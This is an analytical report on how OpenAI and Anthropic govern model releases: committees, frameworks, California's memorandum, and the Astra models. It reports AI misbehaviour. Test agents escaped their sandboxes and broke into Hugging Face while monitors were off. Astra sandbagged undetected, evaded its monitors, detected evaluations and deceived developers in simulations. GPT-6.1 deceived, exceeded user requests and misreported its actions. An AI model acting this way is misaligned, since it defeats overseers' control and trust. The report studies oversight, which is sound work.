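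Under the framework, only the board can override the chief executive. Its power to reverse decisions is broader than a veto because the board could also reverse a refusal and order a release.

### What OpenAI writes down

OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG, the SAG's decision and its reasoning. This covers approvals as well as objections, which in one respect is more than the Common Rule requires. But OpenAI doesn't have to record vote counts or dissent, and the chief executive doesn't have to explain in writing why a release went against the SAG's advice.

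Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information. This right can help employees find out when leadership has overridden the SAG, for example by releasing a model without the stronger safeguards the SAG recommended. Any employee can then report a suspected breach under the company's policy for raising concerns.

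The public gets less information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. Because these disclosures accompany releases, they also don't show how many models the reviewers turned down.

The quality of the records depends on the staff who prepare them. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The framework requires the reports but doesn't say which team must write them, so a reorganization would not by itself violate it.

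### The promised revision

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to change the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and another, called Astra, appeared to be reaching the Critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a rewrite, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the word "evolve" and gives no date. The new version is supposed to combine monitoring, alignment work and security measures across training and deployment.

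OpenAI had apparently not published the promised revision by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, mentions a framework in progress for the safety documents it calls for before large training runs, but doesn't make clear whether that framework is the revision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is an overview of existing safeguards.

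The April 2025 text therefore still seems to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records the release of the first Critical model on 3 September, under the existing framework. OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model became Critical, but it had not made this a rule, so the release was not necessarily a breach. The 2025 text doesn't specify safeguards for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has specified them. OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra in separate posts, including *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before the launch, but outsiders had no earlier published standard to compare them with.

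The August announcement mentions no change to who decides. Revisions to the rules also go through the ordinary procedure, in which the SAG recommends, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can therefore approve changes to the rules that govern the chief executive's own decisions.

### How the Safety and Security Committee became independent

When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May 2024, four directors led it: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees were also members, so six of the nine original members worked for the company they were supposed to oversee. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

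Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, which led to changes in the committee itself. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members named were D'Angelo and Seligman, who stayed on, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. The list no longer included Altman or any other employee.

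The committee also gained the power, "along with the full board", to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its safety concerns. It is unclear from this wording whether the committee could delay a release by itself. Company leaders were to brief the committee on major models, but it would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. This contact is important because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had depended on him for information about safety reviews.

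In the same announcement, OpenAI said the committee would approve an integrated safety and security framework for model launches. The *Preparedness Framework* published seven months later doesn't require the committee's approval for revisions.

### The agreement with California

When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and could have objected to the reorganization. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records the commitments on which the office based its agreement not to object. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection with similar safety terms at about the same time.

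Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance against its public purpose. The rule belongs in the corporation's charter, so it has more legal weight than a company policy. It doesn't always favour caution. A director could support a risky launch by arguing that delay would deprive medical researchers of a useful tool, or that the model's revenue would pay for safety research, but could not properly support it because investors expect it.

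Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the Foundation, not of OpenAI Group. It also requires the two organizations to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review decisions and the full board can reverse them. The difference could matter if the committee says nothing, because the launch would then be blocked only if it needed the committee's approval. According to the memorandum, the approval right matches OpenAI's practice before the reorganization, so the framework may understate the committee's role.

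A contract alone would give the committee a fairly weak legal claim, as Schuett and colleagues warned about outside ethics boards. The Foundation has another means of enforcement because it appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them, but that power belongs to the Foundation's whole board, not to the committee.

Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on OpenAI Group's. Kolter was to hold the post when the reorganization took effect. The chair can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives all the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else the board learns about safety. This is a much better position than the directors had in 2023. But if executives withhold something from OpenAI Group's directors, the chair won't receive it through this right either.

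Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (paragraph 24). OpenAI can rewrite its own framework but needs the attorney general's written consent to end the memorandum.

### Halting a model that has passed

Paragraph 11 gives the SSC authority to require safeguards or halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Without those words, OpenAI could argue that the committee's job was only to check that staff had applied the thresholds correctly, which would make its review a rule check carried out by people.

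Suppose a new model scores just below the High threshold on every hacking test. The tests are sound, the staff have followed the procedure and the chief executive has approved the launch. The committee then learns that a wave of attacks has left hospitals unusually vulnerable that month, and decides that the launch should wait. That judgement is a reason to stop the launch in itself, so the committee doesn't have to find a mistake in the tests or pretend that the model has crossed a threshold.

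Paragraph 11 lets the committee block a release that the thresholds would allow, but it does not let the committee release a model that they would hold back. The chief executive, who decides first, can approve a model that has crossed a threshold after judging that its safeguards are good enough.

Under the invented error rates used earlier, a decision-maker who may approve models that fail the rule check lets through 28 percent of the models that should not be released. If the committee then reviews those models as a second stage and wrongly approves 20 percent of them, with mistakes independent of the first decision-maker's, the figure falls to about 6 percent. If the committee hears only the executives' case and always agrees, the figure stays at 28 percent.

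The memorandum contains no procedure for overruling an individual halt. The Foundation's board gave the committee its authority through a written resolution in September 2024 and could presumably reduce it with another. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before any material change to that authority, but doesn't need permission.

### Four gaps and what OpenAI could answer

OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee must approve each model in advance, how long it has to answer or whether anyone can overrule it. The attorney general, who can go to court, must promptly receive the contract and any material amendments, which is a safeguard against a contract that falls short of the memorandum. This access is less useful for spotting a breach, because an employee who sees a suspicious launch has no text to compare it with.

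The memorandum also doesn't define "safety and security". The imaginary recruitment model harms people with foreign names by marking them down, but a company lawyer might say that this is a matter of fairness and outside the committee's remit. Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to reducing risks to teenagers and others, which suggests that the parties were thinking about more than weapons and hacking, though it doesn't mention the committee. There is a good argument for leaving the term undefined, because a definition written in 2025 would probably have missed some harms that appeared later. Whether this helps depends on who interprets the term first. If the committee does, it can read the term broadly and wait for someone to object. If OpenAI Group decides which matters to send to the committee, a narrow reading could prevent the committee from reviewing the recruitment model at all.

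A third weakness is that directors can sit on both the committee and OpenAI Group's board. Only the committee's chair and, within a year of the reorganization, one other Foundation director must stay off that board, and the other director need not be on the committee. The remaining members could approve a business plan that depends on a spring launch and then help decide whether the launch is safe. OpenAI can point out that paragraph 8 binds them to the mission in both roles and that they must take yearly training on their duties. Sitting on both would also let them hear about products early, but the chair gets the same information as an observer, without a vote on the business plan, so the overlap isn't necessary for that. The rule about the mission is more persuasive, although it is hard to prove which interest a director had in mind.

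Finally, the public can't enforce the memorandum. Its terms apply only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so a customer or an employee would probably have no claim under it. This is normal in charity law, where the attorney general usually acts for the public, and letting anyone sue would invite lawsuits from competitors. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. But nothing in the memorandum requires the SSC to attend those meetings, or OpenAI to report a release that the SSC opposed, so an attorney general who is willing to enforce the memorandum may still not hear about a breach.

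### Persuasion and the scope of the review

Until April 2025 the framework also tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI now handles this risk outside the framework, through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. Both points have some force, and it is hard to set a test score above which a model would be too persuasive to release. But the framework's criteria also exclude many other harms that an ethics review should consider, because a tracked risk has to be measurable and its harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Discrimination in hiring usually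 builds up over many small decisions, and a slow loss of trust in elections may never be clearly measurable.

The SAG's work under the framework is therefore a review of catastrophic risk, not a full ethics review. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published to meet legal requirements, does list harmful manipulation, but favours monitoring after release over testing before it. If a new model were unusually good at changing voters' minds, the SAG could find that the model had crossed no threshold and recommend no further action. The SSC could still hold the model back under paragraph 11 if it heard about the problem and considered it a safety matter.

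## OpenAI's review in use: delays, Astra and a withheld model

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had delayed some releases before the summer of 2026, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. In September OpenAI released its first model at the Critical threshold and withheld that model's successor. It does not appear to have said publicly what part the committee played in either decision.

### What Kolter has disclosed

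Days after the agreement with California, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

Kolter was more open about the committee's remit, which the agreement leaves undefined. He said it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. That is a broad reading, and Kolter is the person best placed to insist on it. But an interview doesn't bind OpenAI's lawyers, and he didn't mention discrimination, so it is unclear whether the committee could stop the imaginary recruitment model.

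Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter answered the question under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times it had delayed models by asking for more information before its final review. He also said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript in a report that carries the names of five people from two nonprofits. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also report the two formal requests.

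Kolter has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he gave a specific number in court, where OpenAI's records could have disproved it. Even Not For Private Gain accepts the testimony as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the clause on halting releases.

The delays caused by requests for data are at least as informative as the two formal delays. If a launch slips because the committee is still waiting for test results, OpenAI must be holding the launch until the committee has finished. The published documents don't make clear whether a release can go ahead before the committee responds, but these delays suggest it cannot.

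The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI's executives may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that caused little disruption. Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't include the names of the models, the length of the delays or the number of models reviewed. Two formal requests would suggest a demanding committee if it had done eight reviews, but a fairly relaxed one if it had done 40.

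### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of oversight

On the day Kolter testified, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly isolated environments began exchanging messages on an improvised board. In July they broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, includes several points at which OpenAI could have stopped them:

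| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages but doesn't understand their significance |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack, and OpenAI then discovers that its own models were responsible |
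| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these evaluations.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The message board probably looked less alarming in May than it does in hindsight, but the decision to resume testing three days after the agents crashed a server is harder to excuse.

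It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. A review before release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but a few part-time directors can't decide overnight whether to stop an evaluation. They could set rules in advance for which incidents staff must report to them, how quickly staff must do so, and which tests must be monitored. If such rules existed in June, either they didn't cover these warnings or staff didn't follow them.

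### Astra's release

OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It slowed development, paused work that did not meet stricter security rules and told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI thus applied the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule for Critical models before it was sure that Astra was one.

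On 18 August OpenAI gave more detail, including that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that outsiders could hardly judge the new security rules because OpenAI had not yet published a full account of the attack. OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August and restarted the largest training run it had paused two days later.

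On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. A model reaches this threshold for hacking if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

The threshold was fixed beforehand, but people had to decide whether Astra had met it. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. No single score shows that a model can do this to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI based its conclusion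 on all the evidence together.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the framework's standard for release. It launched the model two days later. At first only a limited group of organizations had access, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers got access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

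OpenAI had good evidence for the safeguards. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

There was also evidence against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. These monitors were supposed to catch whatever training had failed to prevent. OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place, and that the worrying results came mostly from tests in which researchers had told it to evade monitoring.

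A sensible reviewer could have accepted that answer or asked for better monitors first. OpenAI named neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor the SSC in its posts of 1 and 3 September. The SSC presumably reviewed Astra, since OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee oversees major releases. But the posts don't show whether the SSC reviewed it in early August, when there was time to ask for new tests, or in the two days before the launch.

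Later evidence cast some doubt on the decision. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some simulations, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute noted that Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently elsewhere. Still, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions. Reviewers who saw only the company's own tests would have had little reason to doubt that claim.

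### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

The institute published its findings on the day OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, which had been planned for October. The Wall Street Journal had first reported the decision a few hours earlier. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

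Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them. It also reportedly failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better than GPT-6 at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). An agent that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions without its user noticing.

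The published framework contains no threshold for deception, although "the bar" suggests a fixed score. Jain described the decision as a trade-off in which OpenAI had to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". A model trained to stop at every obstacle will be safe but not very useful.

OpenAI may have had an unpublished numerical limit. After the Hugging Face attack, it said it had strengthened its alignment thresholds, and it now requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. The most likely explanation is that GPT-6.1 did badly on a rule-based check of this kind, and people then made the final decision by judging that its safeguards were inadequate for such a capable model.

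It is also unclear who decided. Altman may have followed the SAG's advice, the launch team may have given up before the case reached him, after the SAG found the safeguards insufficient, or the SSC may have halted the release. The announcement would have been the same in each case, but only a halt by the SSC would show that the committee can stop a launch that executives want.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it. OpenAI had money at stake, and a competitor in the same position might have released the model. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity, because investors had begun to react badly to news about unsafe models, the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

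That makes the case better evidence of restraint than DeepMind's review of AlphaFold, in which the company gave up little. OpenAI's sacrifice was still limited, because it said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To judge that release, an outsider would want to compare the two models' results on the tests GPT-6.1 failed, and to know who decided the improvement was large enough.

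### The committee's critics and its new member

Not For Private Gain published its report in early September, just before Astra's release. The group's main concern about the SSC is capacity. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has any staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

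One of the report's signatories, Nathan Calvin, had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, and the committee can question them, but they work for the company whose launches it reviews. If the committee had two or three analysts of its own, they could read the full test results and tell the members which questions the company's summary had left out. The Foundation may have such analysts without having announced them, since the contract under which OpenAI provides it with staff and services is not public.

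The group also objects that OpenAI had not written its safeguards for Critical models in advance and was improvising Astra's protections "at the moment of need". Brianna Rosen, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said of the August slowdown that a strategy for pacing development "cannot be improvised during a crisis" (eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organization FAR.AI, thought the new measures were probably enough for current agents if OpenAI implemented them well.

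Without an earlier standard for Astra's safeguards, the SSC had to rely more on the judgement of the staff who had designed them. OpenAI partly conceded this in August when it promised to revise the framework. Improvised safeguards can still work, and nobody in April 2025 could have listed every protection that Astra would need.

A third complaint concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it violates this document, which omits the promise to stop development at the Critical threshold and applies mostly to models that outsiders can use. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI is less committed to the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had written in May that the older framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's statement is supported by its actions in August, when it slowed Astra's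 development under a rule found only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

The group's complaint about the boards was soon out of date. When it wrote its report, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and OpenAI had until late October to name a second. On 9 September OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, who led its alignment research until 2021 and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, would join the Foundation's board and the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, but the Foundation says he will be a non-voting observer on the Group's board. His appointment therefore appears to meet the requirement several weeks early.

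Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates new models. The Foundation's announcement says that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That is his government title, so the recusal seems to apply to his work there and not to the SSC, where it would leave him almost nothing to do. The arrangement removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses an expert evaluator.

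Christiano gives the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge of AI safety. If the four members from 2025 all remain, it now has five, and the three who also sit on OpenAI Group's board can outvote Kolter and Christiano. One of the three, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer.

### What outsiders can infer

The committee's confidentiality leaves a very incomplete record of its work:

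| Event | What is public about the SSC's part |
|---|---|
| Releases before 12 May 2026 | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays while it waited for information |
| Hugging Face attack, July | It oversees the investigation |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | A general statement that it oversees major releases |
| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Nothing in OpenAI's quoted statements |

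An outsider can reasonably conclude from this that the committee affects releases, since it meets before launches, asks for evidence and has made OpenAI wait. The two formal requests almost certainly concerned models earlier than Astra, because Kolter testified three months before OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra down.

The number of releases the committee halts is a poor measure of how strict it is. A committee that approves whatever it receives will refuse few models, but so will a strict one if OpenAI's staff stop unsafe models early, as they may have done with GPT-6.1. Outsiders could tell the two apart by comparing what executives first proposed with what OpenAI eventually released, but they see only the releases.

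There are good reasons to keep some of the proceedings secret. Members may speak more frankly in private, and a detailed account of how Astra broke into a browser would help criminals. Neither reason applies to a list of the models the committee reviewed, with the date and result of each review. Kolter disclosed part of such a list in open court only because of a lawsuit, and the disclosure did OpenAI no obvious harm.

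OpenAI could publish the rest in the report on progress towards its mission that its agreement with California requires it to make public at least once a year. It had not published the first report by early September, when Not For Private Gain asked it to state in the report when and how the SSC had used its powers, and when the committee had learned of the incidents that led to the Hugging Face attack. The agreement doesn't specifically require either disclosure.

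## Anthropic's procedure: executives decide, trustees and outsiders review

Anthropic publishes much more of its reasoning than OpenAI does, but gives its overseers less power over a launch. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release, though it works almost entirely in private. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework, jointly decide whether to release a model. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, normally hear about the decision afterwards.

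Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the rules. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It centres on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the catastrophic risks from all its released models and from some that only its staff use.

### From draft to decision

Under section 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop or release models. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

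This gives the overseers a better record than OpenAI's directors had in 2023, because they receive staff objections along with the conclusion. But their review is advisory and starts after the executives have decided. Section 3.4 has no procedure for reversing the decision. The directors could still overrule the chief executive, as a company's board generally can, but they would have to take the initiative.

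The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Read literally, it requires both to approve, which would give the RSO a veto. However, the RSO is an employee, and nothing in the policy protects the RSO from dismissal.

Every Risk Report must explain whether and why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. In this respect, the reports are closer to an ethics review than the work of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which mainly assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. However, the reports cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by an AI system. Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage rules and its research on social impacts, so this policy doesn't require anyone to approve or reject the hypothetical recruitment model.

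### When the board and the trustees must approve

If competitors already sell equally dangerous models, Anthropic could argue that releasing its own would add little to the risk of a catastrophic attack. The policy calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the RSO can't approve the Risk Report alone. The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve it too.

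In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected Anthropic's assessment, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and to push for regulation.

This is the only point in the procedure where the trustees' review is binding. It is a sensible place for binding review, because any developer can argue that others will cause the harm anyway, and if they all accept that argument, none of them stops. But the two executives whose power the exception limits presumably also decide whether it applies. They could give the comparison with competitors a minor place in the report and rest their case on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards. The trustees could object, but only after the executives had approved the report.

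### Releases between reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date may be left out until the next report, so it could be on sale for about seven months before any Risk Report covered it, or about four months if Anthropic published every three months.

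The company does other things in the meantime:

| Occasion | What Anthropic does | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Each new release | Publishes a system card, which describes the model and its test results | The RSO approves "relevant" release decisions |
| Release of a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed publicly | Also publishes an analysis of the new model's risks | The policy names no further approver |
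| A model used only by staff poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion | The policy names no further approver |
| Every three to six months | Publishes a Risk Report | The chief executive and the RSO, plus the board and the LTBT if marginal risk is important |

The steps in section 3.4 apply to Risk Reports. Anthropic doesn't have to put its analysis of a single new model through the same internal criticism or send it to the LTBT before launch. The LTBT gets regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, so it may hear about a launch in time to object, but its trustees can't count on receiving a Risk Report before the model goes on sale. It is also unclear how the exception for marginal risk works between reports, because the board and the LTBT approve reports rather than individual models.

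There is a case for the slower schedule, because Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, which is hard to achieve by a launch date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 50 pages to one risk, sabotage by misaligned models. It also includes a review of that assessment by Claude. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, but it can't replace an independent reviewer because it is the family of models under assessment.

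If the company has let staff use a risky new model since the last report, the next report must also discuss whether that decision still appears reasonable. Dawson and colleagues recommended this kind of retrospective review for research ethics. It can improve later decisions, but the company lacks a review before each release. It could add one by sending the trustees each release analysis a fixed number of days before the launch.

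### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if the company concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each decide that the omissions are serious enough. Since April 2026 the LTBT has also been able to demand a review of all or part of any Risk Report, which is probably its most useful power under the policy.

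Reviewers need experience testing models for dangerous abilities, including knowledge of how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies. Individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a family member, partner or housemate there. Anthropic proposes the reviewers and consults the board, but the LTBT must approve them.

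The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it. Anthropic removes only what it must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They therefore work at the same time as the board, and in the ordinary procedure the executives have already decided. Anthropic hopes to eventually have outsiders finish their review before the board and the trustees begin theirs. Reviewers can't reveal confidential information, but they are otherwise free to publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them.

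METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of outside review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the redacted material was important to the findings.

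METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, which a company reaches roughly when AI doubles the speed of AI progress. If a model's effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, at double speed it would grow 81-fold, as much as in two ordinary years. Anthropic had written in its public report that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

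The review contained a criticism of Anthropic's public account that readers couldn't have worked out themselves, but the review came too late to affect the release of the models it covered. METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months after the report's coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated four days later.

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second a trend.

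The difference could decide whether external review is now compulsory, because that rule applies only when a report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic might argue that no current model has, but this argument would be weak because the policy also lists externally reviewed Risk Reports among the things that Anthropic will do at this threshold. Still, the possibility of such an argument shows how much depends on definitions that the executives propose. Anthropic revised this definition in both April and July, saying that it had proved difficult to put into practice.

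### Reporting a breach

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose whether to send the report to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. For complaints about the RSO, the choices must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update, which includes the complaints that Anthropic could not substantiate. If Anthropic substantiates a complaint that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public. In March 2026 Anthropic published more detailed rules, which let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

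The *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not guarantee a route to the board for complaints about the chief executive, who decides on the same matters as the RSO. It also does not require the company to pass complaints on to the LTBT.

Employees can report a breach only if they know enough to recognize one. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and everyone with ordinary clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, an outside organization checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

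In October 2024, after its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls:

- It had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing whether a model could act autonomously, without amending the policy first. The policy was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step.
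- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that none of these created more than minimal risk. A three-day delay is trivial, and the company deserves some credit for mentioning it. The missing techniques could have been more serious, because testing without them can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic responded by tracking its compliance better and by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the numerical safety margin, which it said nobody could yet measure with confidence.

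The three-day delay counted as a breach only because the policy set a deadline. An outsider would find it much harder to prove that Anthropic had broken its current promise to make Risk Reports "direct, candid, and informative".

### Why version 3.0 moved to published judgement

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The earliest version of its policy listed specific controls for each level of danger. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced many of these details with more general requirements but kept the promise.

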